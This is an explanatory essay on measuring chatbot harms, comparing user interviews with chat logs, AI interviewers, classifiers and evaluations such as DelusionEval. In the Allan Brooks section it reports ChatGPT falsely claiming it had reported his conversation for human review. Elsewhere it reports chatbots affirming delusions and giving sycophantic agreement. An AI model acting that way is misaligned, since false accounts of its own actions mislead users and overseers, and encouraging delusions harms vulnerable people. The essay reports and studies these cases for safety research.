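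The interviews and the chats came from different groups of people. Anthropic recruited the interviewees through websites that pay people for small online jobs, though all of them had another main occupation. The chats came from Claude's users. Anthropic offers five possible explanations for the gap, and each would call for a different test.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The two groups differ | Interview a random sample of Claude users and analyse the same people's chats |
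| People rework Claude's output after the chat | Compare Claude's drafts with the finished documents |
| People use different AI products for different tasks | Ask which product they used for each task, and compare only the tasks done with Claude |
| People's reports don't match what they do | Ask people to describe last week's tasks, then check that week's chats |
| People see their use as more collaborative than it looks in the chats | Ask people to label their own chats using the classifier's definitions |

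The last two tests would work well together. Suppose a man says he mostly collaborates with Claude. If he then labels most of his own chats as automation, as the classifier did, his general impression was wrong. If he labels those same chats as collaboration, perhaps because he had planned a report in his head before typing anything, he and the classifier mean different things by "collaboration".

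A simpler explanation, which Anthropic does not list, is that the interviews count people while the chat analysis counts tasks. Imagine 100 people who each do the same number of tasks with AI. Sixty-five of them collaborate on 60 per cent of their tasks, and the other 35 collaborate on 25 per cent. An interviewer would correctly record that 65 per cent of people mainly collaborate, and a classifier would correctly label about 48 per cent of tasks as collaborative. In Anthropic's chat analysis, about 4 per cent of tasks were left unclassified, and augmentation makes up 49 per cent of the rest. The difference in counting could produce almost the entire gap, even if nobody misremembered anything. Interviewers could check this by asking people what share of their tasks they do each way.

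Embarrassment may also play a part. In the same interviews, 69 per cent of people mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker doesn't tell anyone how they work, and stayed silent when a colleague said they hated AI. People in that position have a reason to describe AI as a partner rather than a substitute, even in a confidential interview.

Interviews can reveal such differences without a transcript. Anthropic also interviewed 125 people in creative jobs. All of them mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, but many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent their own ideas.

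### Companion users who donated their chats

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats totaling 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. They measured companionship in three ways and used a language model to classify participants' descriptions and chats.

| Measure of companionship | People covered | Share |
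|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their main reason for using chatbots | 1,131 | 11.8% |
| Described the chatbot in such terms, for example as a "friend" | 1,131 | 51.0% |
| Had at least one chat classified as companionship | 237 donors | 92.9% |

The three measures set very different standards, so the differences between their results don't necessarily show that users hide or fail to notice how attached they are. A woman who mostly uses Character.AI for fun but had one heartfelt talk with a character would count only in the last row, and her survey answer would still be true. The donors also chose to share their chats, so they may differ from everyone else. A fair comparison would give all three figures for the same 237 people.

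Counting anyone with at least one companionship chat also magnifies classifier errors. The donors gave about 20 sessions each, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sessions would flag at least one session for about 64 per cent of people who had no companionship chats. Errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however, because Zhang and colleagues found emotional and social support in 80.3 per cent of the donated sessions.

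One of the published figures looks wrong. The paper also reports that 47.8 per cent of people who did not name companionship as their main use had at least one companionship chat. About 133 people in the whole survey named companionship. Even if all of them had donated at least one companionship chat, the share of donors with such a chat could not have been higher than about 77 per cent, well below the reported 92.9 per cent. The chats probably contain more companionship than the survey answers suggest, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

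Role-play makes the chats harder to interpret. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0 per cent of sessions, and the researchers acknowledge that such scenes can be part of a story rather than a continuing relationship. A man who acts out a romance between two characters may be right to call it entertainment, but the word fits less well if he checks in with the same character every night before he sleeps. A classifier that reads one session at a time can't easily distinguish the two uses, and he may not be sure which one describes his own.

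*Living with AI Companions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, supports the idea that the survey question caused part of the gap. Earlier answers had shown that people combined uses, so the researchers asked them to rate companionship, productivity, entertainment and curiosity separately instead of choosing one main use. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up, 153 had described more than one type of use in the first survey.

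The three measures in the original study gave very different percentages, but all of them linked companionship to lower well-being. This agreement is more informative than matching percentages would have been, because the measures are prone to different errors. A person may be embarrassed to tick "companionship", and a classifier may mistake a story for a relationship, but these errors are unlikely to affect the same people. The agreement doesn't show that companionship lowers well-being, since unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion.

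The measures did disagree on whether people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being. They did in the analyses based on survey answers and descriptions, but not in the analysis based on chats. The survey's measure of intensity included how proud people were of using chatbots. Cheerful people may report both more pride and higher well-being, which would link intensity to well-being even if using chatbots more had no effect on it.

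### When one of the sources is wrong

A disagreement between someone's account and a log points to an error only when both are about the same fact. Someone who says "I mainly use it for fun" may be right even if the log shows three romantic evenings, but "I have never used it romantically" would conflict with that log unless the evenings were fiction or someone else was using the account. Researchers who want to test people's accounts against logs therefore need to ask about details that logs record, such as whether something happened last week, how often, and who started it.

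Which source to believe depends on the fact in dispute. A complete log can settle who wrote what, but the user is the better source on whether she was joking. If a classifier's label contradicts the user's account, the label may be wrong even if the log is accurate, so someone should read the passage before doubting the user.

When a transcript and a person's account disagree, showing the person the passage is often the quickest way to settle the question. For example, a classifier might flag a woman's chats for romantic attachment when she has told an interviewer that she feels none. If she reads the passage and explains that she was drafting a scene for a novel, the classifier was probably wrong. If she says she had forgotten how strongly she felt that month, her first answer was wrong. If she says she meant every word that evening but has never thought of it as attachment, the researcher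 learns that the label differs from her experience. Her explanation could still be mistaken or defensive, especially if the passage embarrasses her.

### Allan Brooks's logs

Allan Brooks's case shows that researchers can learn much more from one person when they have his account, his complete log and someone who can check the company's systems. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read more than a million words of Brooks's chats with his permission and described them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). The chats took about 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

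Brooks's account and the log agree on the main points. He told OpenAI that ChatGPT had insisted the fate of the world was in his hands and had urged him to report security flaws to government agencies. In the log, Adler found ChatGPT building up the same beliefs, along with the idea that signals from Brooks's future self proved he couldn't die.

But the log also contains false statements that neither Brooks nor a classifier could have checked. When Brooks realised he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it had done so, and later that the chat was "marked for human review" as a serious incident. ChatGPT could not do this, but the messages were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. An analyst who believed these messages would have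 wrongly recorded that OpenAI's safety process had worked.

Adler also ran some of OpenAI's published classifiers on the chats. Futurism reported that they flagged more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent for affirming that Brooks was unique. The agreement figure comes from one sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. These results support Brooks's description of a chatbot that encouraged him.

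The flags don't show that OpenAI could have picked him out from its other users. ChatGPT may also agree in most of its replies to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, and we can't tell how unusual 85 per cent is without the rates for ordinary chats. The agreement classifier probably comes from the later set of 53 that Phang and colleagues used only on chats from the trial. It is not among the 25 they ran on everyday ChatGPT use. OpenAI could settle the question by running the classifier on a random sample of long conversations.

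Brooks wrote to OpenAI himself, so the company did not need a classifier to learn about his case. He told the support team that the experience had "a severe psychological impact" on him and offered to send full transcripts. The team replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team, but received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. On his third attempt he attached files of excerpts, so the team had both his account and part of the log. According to Adler, OpenAI still did not engage with the details. OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

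## Can AI interviewers make qualitative research large enough?

Steven Adler could check Allan Brooks's account against a million words of chat because he was studying one man. Even an ordinary interview might take a researcher eight hours: one to recruit and prepare, one to conduct the interview, two to correct the software's transcript and four to code the text. The table applies these rough estimates to a typical study and to one a thousand times larger.

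| Work | 20 interviews | 20,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and preparing | 20 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Interviewing | 20 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Correcting transcripts | 40 hours | 40,000 hours |
| Coding | 80 hours | 80,000 hours |
| Total | 160 hours | 160,000 hours |

One researcher could finish the small study in about a month. The large one would take 100 researchers a year, or 50 if the estimates are double the true figure. An AI interviewer can talk to thousands of people at once, and a typed conversation needs no transcribing. If a language model also codes the answers, researchers would have to do very little of the 160,000 hours of work.

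### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude that plans and conducts interviews and helps to analyse them. Anthropic divides its work into three stages:

1. Planning. Staff give it the research goal, their hypotheses about the people it will interview and advice on good interviewing. It drafts the questions and the order of the conversation, and researchers edit the draft.
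2. Interviewing. It holds a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person, covering the planned questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers.
3. Analysis. A researcher works with it to answer the research questions and pick out quotations. A separate AI tool groups the answers into themes and counts how many people raised each one.

An interviewer that knows what the researchers expect to find may steer people towards it, so the human review of the plan is important.

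The first test was Anthropic's study of how people use AI at work, which covered 1,250 people, including 125 scientists. Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent, so outsiders can check its analysis, which they can't do with its studies of private chats. Of the participants, 97.6 per cent rated their satisfaction at five or more out of seven, and about 97 per cent said the conversation had captured their thoughts well. These ratings show that people will tolerate an AI interviewer, at least for a short talk about work. They are weaker evidence that the interviews were deep, because participants can't know what a better interviewer would have drawn out of them.

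### What 80,508 people said about harm

In December 2025, Anthropic invited people with personal Claude accounts to be interviewed about their hopes and fears for AI. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes this as probably the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls that plausible and names the Shoah Foundation's archive of genocide testimonies as an earlier benchmark. This comparison is based on the number of participants, so a survivor's testimony and a short chat about AI count equally.

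The interviewer asked what people had last used AI for and what they would have it do if they could wave a magic wand. It then asked whether AI had already taken a step towards that vision, and whether it could develop in ways that went against the vision or their values. Claude-based classifiers sorted the answers. They also searched each full interview for five harms and labelled whether the person was describing something they had experienced or something they anticipated.

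| Harm | Raised it | From experience | In anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's unreliability leads to bad decisions | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| AI costs time instead of saving it | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| People lose the ability to think for themselves ("cognitive atrophy") | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| AI takes people's work or income | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| People become emotionally dependent on AI | 12% | 5% | 7% |

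Five per cent of the sample is about 4,000 people, but not all of them said they were dependent themselves, because Anthropic also counted harm that people had seen in others as experience. This matters most for cognitive atrophy, which 24 per cent of teachers reported from experience, presumably because they had seen it in their students. That figure can't be turned into a share of students, because ten teachers at one school might all be describing the same few teenagers, or each a different class of thirty.

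Some answers describe harm that would be very hard to find in a transcript. A South Korean user confided in Claude when a friendship became strained, and lost the friend. A student in Japan felt Claude was deciding the limits of its role, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". This is close to the distortion of value judgments that Sharma and colleagues did not find in their main sample. An American said Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of their family's problems and should have been more critical.

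A large sample makes such finds more likely. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, a random sample of this size would include about eight of them. Interviews can also reveal uses that look minor in chat traffic. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay on the study, points out that emotional conversations made up only 2.9 per cent of Claude chats in Anthropic's earlier analysis, while 16 per cent of people interviewed raised emotional support as a benefit. The gap is less surprising than it looks, because the first figure is a share of chats and the second a share of people, but a company that relied on traffic alone could easily underrate emotional support.

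People who valued emotional support were also about three times as likely as others to worry about dependence. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the same qualities in AI produce both the benefit and the harm. That may be right, but the two subjects are closely related, and someone who talks about their feelings at all is more likely to mention both.

### Who was missing, and who was asking

Everyone in the study was a current Claude user who chose to take part. People who had closed their accounts after a frightening experience with a chatbot could not see the invitation, while people who had come to depend on Claude were probably online that week. Suppose 100 people had suffered each kind of harm, and 80 of the frightened users had left while 80 of the dependent users had stayed. The invitation could then reach 20 frightened users and 80 dependent ones, so dependence would look four times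 as common as frightening experiences even though both had harmed the same number of people.

People who don't use AI also have different opinions about it. In a separate survey by Anthropic, 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't use it at all. Using AI may calm people, or worried people may avoid it. Either way, interviewing only users would make the public seem less worried than it is. Anthropic corrected a similar error the day after it published its interview study, changing a statement that 67 per cent of "people" view AI positively to refer to interviewees.

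The order of the questions could also have lowered the counts of harm. People described their hopes and successes first, and were then asked about their concerns in terms of what would go against those hopes. *What do you want from AI?* says the study's appendix reports that 97.6 per cent of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1 per cent about their concerns. Some people may have had few concerns, and others may have been tired by then. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking half the participants about harm first.

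The interviewer was also the product many of them were discussing. The South Korean user told it, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." For this person, the research tool was also the chatbot that had replaced the friend. A user who is fond of Claude may hesitate to criticise it when Claude is conducting the interview, though this one did not.

The same feature could make people more open. *What do you want from AI?* reports that Anthropic's researchers were struck by how candid people were, and thought one reason was that confiding in a machine carries little social risk. A reader who had run large surveys inside other products replied that plain open-ended questions also draw intensely personal answers. The study can't show whether the AI interviewer made people more candid, because everyone had the same one. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an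 AI, a person or a written form, and compare what they disclosed.

Finally, the percentages come from classifiers, which make errors, here across 70 languages. They also depend on what people brought up. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, inferred career stage for only about half of the respondents, and who benefited from AI's productivity gains for only about a quarter. It recommends confirming the findings with surveys that ask directly. The 12 per cent who raised dependence were not asked about it directly either, and a direct question might have produced a much higher figure.

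### How deep did the interviews go?

Anthropic says its approach bridges the usual trade-off between depth and volume. Two participants have published what they present as their full interviews, which allows a small test of the claim. Two interviews out of 80,508 can't show what was typical, and people who post their transcripts may have had unusually interesting ones. But both interviews opened with the same request not to share anything private, such as health details. This request protects participants' privacy but also discourages them from describing psychological harm.

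*anthropic research subject #80,508* is a software developer's account of an interview in which they talked mostly about coding and creative control. They mentioned a bad episode from a couple of years before only when the interviewer asked if they had anything to add. While stressed and ill, they had confided in a chatbot, which latched on to their insecurities and encouraged them to keep "spiraling". They were in a bad state for several days.

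An experienced interviewer would probably have asked what the chatbot wrote, when the conversation became harmful, whether anyone noticed and how the developer got out of it. Anthropic Interviewer instead asked how AI systems should be designed to avoid such harm. The developer gave a thoughtful answer about safety features and cultural change. The AI thanked them for being candid about the episode but asked nothing more about it.

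The interviewer also described the episode as "losing your sense of self", which the developer had not said. The developer did not object, and a classifier that read the whole transcript might have recorded a loss of identity that only the interviewer had mentioned. Anthropic could reduce this risk by coding only the participant's words, although short answers such as "yes, exactly" make no sense without the question.

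In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual effects artist said that life was very hard and that they were bad at it. The AI interviewer thanked them and moved on. To its credit, it returned to the remark near the end and called it vulnerable. But it then asked how an AI assistant would change the way the artist felt about themselves, treating a remark about despair, or perhaps only exhaustion, as part of its question about visions for AI.

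Both interviews drew out more than a questionnaire would have. The artist explained what it was like to see ten years of skill lose its value, and the developer disclosed something late in the interview that a tick-box could not have recorded. Both interviews read like very good open-ended surveys. A study of harm would need a different plan, with time to stay on one episode, and a new prompt could partly provide that.

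### AI and human interviewers compared

Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel, economists at the London School of Economics, built a free AI interviewer and tested it in several ways. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to avoid leading questions, ask for concrete events and try to understand how people see their own lives (*Conversations at Scale*, 2025).

In one test, researchers randomly assigned 466 Americans either to an AI interview about what made their lives meaningful or to a form with open text boxes. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interview and 190 on the form. Two sociology students then compared 20 pairs of responses and found the interview more informative in 75 per cent of their judgments and the form more informative in 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that an AI interviewer gets more information from people than a form does. But 460 words is still far less than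 the roughly 6,000 that someone produces by speaking for 40 minutes of an hour-long interview, at 150 words a minute.

The interview also seems to have changed what people thought. Afterwards, 52 per cent of those interviewed said they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning, compared with 41 per cent of those who had filled in the form. That change may be welcome in an interview about meaning, but in one about harm, a user who was unsure whether a chatbot had damaged a friendship may leave more certain than the facts justify.

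In another test, graders with training in sociology read transcripts of four kinds of interview without being told which was which. They scored each interviewer from 1 to 5 against what an expert could have achieved.

| Interviewer | Score against an expert face to face | Score against an expert using text chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| AI, by text | 2.8 | 3.2 |
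| Human, by text | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the gap between face-to-face human interviews and AI voice interviews could easily be chance. The gap between face-to-face human interviews and AI text interviews, the form closest to Anthropic's study, is at the edge of what chance would explain. The graders also saw only the words of the spoken interviews, so they couldn't credit an interviewer for a well-judged silence or for noticing that someone was close to tears.

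The human interviewers did worst when they had to type. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Can AI interview?*. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained but inexpert human interviewer. Both kinds of interview lasted about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 per cent more text from students. *AInterviewer* (2026), which may describe the same experiment, attributes the difference to the time people need to compose questions. Human interviewers got slightly more specific answers, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. Text chat therefore keeps human interviewers from doing much of what they do well, so better results for AI in text chat don't show that it would do better in person.

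Other research is mixed on whether the AI's follow-up questions help. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which people preferred an AI interviewer that adapted its questions over one with fixed questions, but didn't give it richer answers. They also cite Chopra and Haaland, whose AI interviews about investing predicted people's choices eight months later, which suggests that people were not just making conversation.

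Geiecke and Jaravel's model dates from May 2024, and *AInterviewer* used a small open model. Current models would very likely ask better questions, but they wouldn't bring back the users who had left. None of these experiments set out to interview people a chatbot had harmed.

### Should a language model interpret the answers?

Geiecke and Jaravel also tested a model as a coder. When it labelled the topics people had raised about meaning in life, it agreed with human coders about 84 per cent as closely as they agreed with one another. In a second study, on French voters, the correlation between the model and a research assistant averaged 0.68 across the reasons people gave, but was 0.44 for one reason. The average can therefore look acceptable even when the model applies one code badly, and that may be the code a safety team cares about.

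Many qualitative researchers object to more than the error rate. In 2025, Braun and Clarke, who see coding as interpretation, joined Tanisha Jowsey and others in an open letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. More than 400 researchers signed it. They argued that a language model only simulates making meaning, that qualitative research should remain a human practice, and that the AI industry harms the environment and exploits workers in poorer countries.

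Researchers who disagree have replied that a researcher can use a model critically, for example to search for passages that contradict a theme, and still take responsibility for the interpretation. This reasonably answers the first objection but not the third, since careful use also consumes electricity. The second objection concerns what the research is for, so no test of accuracy could refute it.

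For a company, the dispute is fairly narrow because it doesn't cover counting how many people mention dependence, which is measurement. It concerns the reflexive analysis the letter describes, such as deciding what dependence means to the people who live with it. Nobody could do that for all of Anthropic's study, because reading each interview for five minutes would take one person about four years. But a researcher could read 400 randomly chosen interviews for 15 minutes each in 100 hours, and might notice things like the question that led the developer away from the bad episode. A model summarising the same interview might well report only the thoughtful answer about design.

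### What AI interviewers are good for

AI interviewers are suited to finding out what kinds of harm people report, in which countries and in what words. Geiecke and Jaravel show how to then quantify the answers. They had an AI interview 800 Americans about the Trump administration's policies, drew 35 lines of reasoning from the answers and put them to 300 new people in an ordinary survey. Among those with a negative view of the policies, 82 per cent said the survey covered all their main reasons, as did 76.5 per cent of those with a positive view. A company could study harm the same way, as long as the final survey went to a random sample that included former users.

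AI interviewers also suit short, repeated interviews. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may analyse a person's answers across several studies, and it has planned a study of Claude's effects on wellbeing over time. If people take part early and then stop using Claude, the company will at least know who they are and could write to ask why they stopped.

AI interviewers are a poor choice for estimating how common a harm is, because participants volunteer, and interviewing more volunteers does not make the sample representative. They also cannot yet replace a skilled interviewer in phenomenological work, where a whole interview may concern one moment. Studies that recruit through a pop-up in the chatbot miss users' relatives and partners, although a company could invite them in other ways.

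People in crisis need a human interviewer. In the study of meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel programmed their tool to close the chat and show links to mental health services if an answer suggested depression. This precaution is sensible in a survey on another subject, but in a study of psychological harm it would cut off the people the researchers most need to hear from, perhaps just after they had said something painful for the first time. Without such a rule, a language model would have to judge alone whether someone was in danger, and in the chat logs from delusional spirals, chatbots sometimes replied very badly to people who were in danger.

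AI interviewers also pose a risk for people with delusions about AI. A man who believes that Claude is conscious and has chosen him might take an invitation from Claude to talk about his life as confirmation.

The best argument against banning AI interviews is the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT what she had not told her therapist. Some people may disclose a crisis only to a machine, and a ban could mean that no researcher ever hears from them. But her case also shows what can happen when nobody else is told. If someone discloses a crisis to an AI interviewer, it should stop collecting data and offer to connect them with a person trained to help, who needs to be available at that moment.

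## How could an AI company combine transcripts and interviews in safety work?

In March 2025, OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the company responded slowly and that its investigators were searching chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress. The company had these users' accounts before it began looking for distress, but nobody used them to decide what to search for.

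A company could routinely start with interviews to identify a harm and its early signs, which researchers would write into a codebook. A classifier would apply the codebook to chats, and researchers would interview some of the users it flagged and some it did not. They would use the results to correct the estimate of how common the harm is and to supply cases for testing new models. They would then run a randomised trial to examine whether the chatbot causes the harm.

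### From interviews to a classifier

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot draws people away from family and friends. Relatives mention isolation far more often than users do, so interviewers would ask both what happened before contact stopped. People might describe chatting through the night, cancelling a visit to finish a conversation, or asking the chatbot what was wrong with a brother who had said he was worried.

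Researchers would turn these signs into codebook entries with definitions, examples and exclusions. An entry for withdrawal might read: "The user gives up time with a particular person to keep talking to the chatbot. Include cancelled plans and ignored calls. Exclude fiction and cases where the user ended contact for another reason." Researchers could also record contexts drawn from Microsoft's taxonomy, such as past trauma. The people interviewed should see a draft, because they may know which signs could also appear in an ordinary busy week.

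After two people have tested the codebook on the same chats, a classifier can apply it to all users' chats. It should process each user's chats in order and produce one flag per user, because a single cancelled dinner means little and the company wants to know how many people are affected.

### Interviewing people the classifier did not flag

Suppose the company has 1,000,000 users and the classifier flags 3,000. Researchers interview random samples of flagged and unflagged users, using a definition of harm they fixed in advance.

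| | Users | Interviewed | Harmed, among those interviewed | Estimated harmed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 997,000 | 3,000 | 6 (0.2%) | 1,994 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,300 | 126 | 3,194 |

About 62 per cent of the harmed users were never flagged. If the researchers had interviewed only flagged users, they would have found 1,200 harmed people and missed about 2,000 others.

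The 3,000 flags are close to the estimated total of 3,194 only because 1,800 false alarms nearly cancel out 1,994 missed cases. The company's published count would look accurate, but a safety feature that switched on for flagged users would miss most of the people it was meant for and interrupt 1,800 others.

The researchers don't need the Rogan-Gladen correction here, because the interviews estimate the harm in each group directly. But they must keep the groups separate. Dividing 126 by 3,300 would give 3.8 per cent, about twelve times the correct estimate of 0.32 per cent, because the researchers deliberately interviewed flagged users at a much higher rate than other users.

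The estimate is weakest for unflagged users, because it rests on six cases that each represent about 332 people. The 95 per cent range for unflagged harmed users runs from roughly 730 to 4,350. If the flagged figure is right, the classifier could have missed anywhere from 38 to 78 per cent of all harmed users. With 300 unflagged interviews instead of 3,000, the researchers would have a better than even chance of finding no cases.

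Interviewers can also make mistakes. If they wrongly recorded harm for one unflagged person in 1,000, about three of the six cases would be errors. A second researcher should therefore judge every unflagged case independently and, if the person agrees, speak to a relative.

At eight hours each, 3,300 interviews would take about 16 researchers a year. To save time, the company could start with a short questionnaire or an AI interviewer. Researchers could then interview everyone whose answers suggest withdrawal, plus a random sample of the rest to catch cases the first stage missed. The company could also interview a larger share of the users who scored just below the threshold for a flag, where missed cases are probably most common, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

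### What if harmed people don't reply?

The estimate assumes that harmed and unharmed people are equally likely to accept an interview. But harmed people who have withdrawn from their families may ignore a researcher too, while those who are angry with the company may welcome the chance to talk. The table shows what the same interview results would imply under three assumptions about who accepts.

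| Harmed people's chance of accepting, compared with others' | Harmed and flagged | Harmed and not flagged | Total | Share never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 1,714 | 3,980 | 5,694 | 70% |
| Equally likely | 1,200 | 1,994 | 3,194 | 62% |
| Twice as likely | 750 | 998 | 1,748 | 57% |

The total varies more than threefold, while the share of missed cases varies much less, but only because each row assumes the same behaviour in both groups. If harmed people were half as likely to accept in the unflagged group alone, the share would rise to 77 per cent. The statistical range from 730 to 4,350 covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not uncertainty about these assumptions.

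Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people who decline to take part just one question, such as whether they see less of anyone close to them than a year ago. They should also draw the sample from everyone who used the product at the start of the study, so that people who have since closed their accounts are still invited. Payment also helps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised its hourly rate from £12 to £18 for the second session of a trial on AI advice, and about 95 per cent of people came back. However, they had already volunteered once, and getting people to volunteer the first time is harder.

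### Turning real cases into tests

The company can also use chats donated by interviewed users to test a new model before release. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) built such a test with logs from the Stanford study of delusional spirals, which came from 18 people who had reported harm.

They cut the logs into 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, and people checked that each stretch contained the behaviour it was supposed to test. The model under test receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A second model checks that reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The test then restores the original chatbot's reply and moves on to the user's next real message, so the model under test never continues a conversation shaped by its own replies.

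| Replies that showed | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional behaviour | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship behaviour, such as romantic affection | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Help or encouragement for harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

When the researchers ran both models on the same conversations, the rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, a large improvement. A company that instead compared GPT-5.4 with the original replies, most of which GPT-4o wrote, would find a drop of about 71 percentage points. The first comparison is fairer because the researchers had picked these stretches of conversation for their bad replies, so a second attempt was likely to be better even from the same model.

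Selection may not explain the whole gap between the two GPT-4o columns. The original chatbot may have had access to the user's earlier conversations or to instructions that the test leaves out. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that the test may underestimate how often this behaviour occurs in real products.

Replies also failed to discourage self-harm more often in longer conversations. The failure rate rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* calls for safety tests that follow how a conversation develops, and this result supports that call. Such tests are hard to share, however, because Moore and colleagues could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer conversations.

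Because the user's messages are fixed, the test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the person down or sent them to another chatbot. Researchers can simulate those reactions by having a language model play the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, using 30 simulated users with particular psychiatric vulnerabilities. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, they found that worrying behaviour was widespread, though less so in newer models. A simulated user's reactions are guesses, but interviews can improve them. If several interviewees say that being contradicted made them suspect a cover-up, the simulated user should sometimes react that way too.

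Moore and colleagues caution that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe. The 18 people they studied had delusional spirals, so a model could pass the test and still encourage a lonely user to skip dinner with friends. The company would need to add cases of withdrawal from its own interviews, and keep some of those cases out of training so that a better score reflects more than training on the test cases.

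### Finding out whether the chatbot is the cause

The interviews might show that 3,194 people lost contact with someone close, but some would have lost contact anyway. The AI Security Institute's trial is a useful model for estimating how many. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population, and each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

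The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups talked to a chatbot about a problem with health, work or relationships, and the researchers varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete steps or included personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards and two to three weeks later.

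At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. But the quality of advice does matter to them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes another experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

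People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The most instructive result for a safety team is that about 6 to 8 per cent of people in every group got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. An interviewer who met only the advice groups could have collected more than 100 true accounts of people who felt worse after talking to a chatbot about their problems. The advice was probably not the reason, because a similar share of the hobby group also got worse.

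However, the hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out harm from chatting itself. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) included a comparison group that didn't use AI. Participants reflected on their careers for four days, either with a chatbot or in an ordinary online journal, and filled in a daily survey. The chatbot users ended up less committed to their career plans. Researchers would have to interview them to learn whether they had lost confidence or sensibly dropped a bad plan.

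The advice trial also couldn't have detected a rare harm. If advice seriously harmed one person in 1,000, it would have added about two cases to the hundred or more who got worse anyway. Luettgau and colleagues limited the trial to one short conversation partly for ethical reasons, and they say their results don't extend to vulnerable people who use chatbots heavily for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes somewhat closer to such use. Its participants talked to an AI four days a week, and the researchers adjusted how strongly the AI sought a relationship with participants.

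A company that suspects its chatbot of isolating people can't ethically assign anyone to be isolated, but it can give a protective feature to a random half of its users. Researchers on OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab suggested one such feature, a prompt to take a break during very long sessions. If 0.32 per cent of users would otherwise lose contact with someone close and the prompts halved that rate, the company would need about 15,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for long interviews but manageable with a short survey. Interviews with a few dozen people from each group could then explain the result, including whether anyone found the prompts insulting.

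### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI already has people reading dangerous chats. Its *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. The team seems overstretched. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to deal with.

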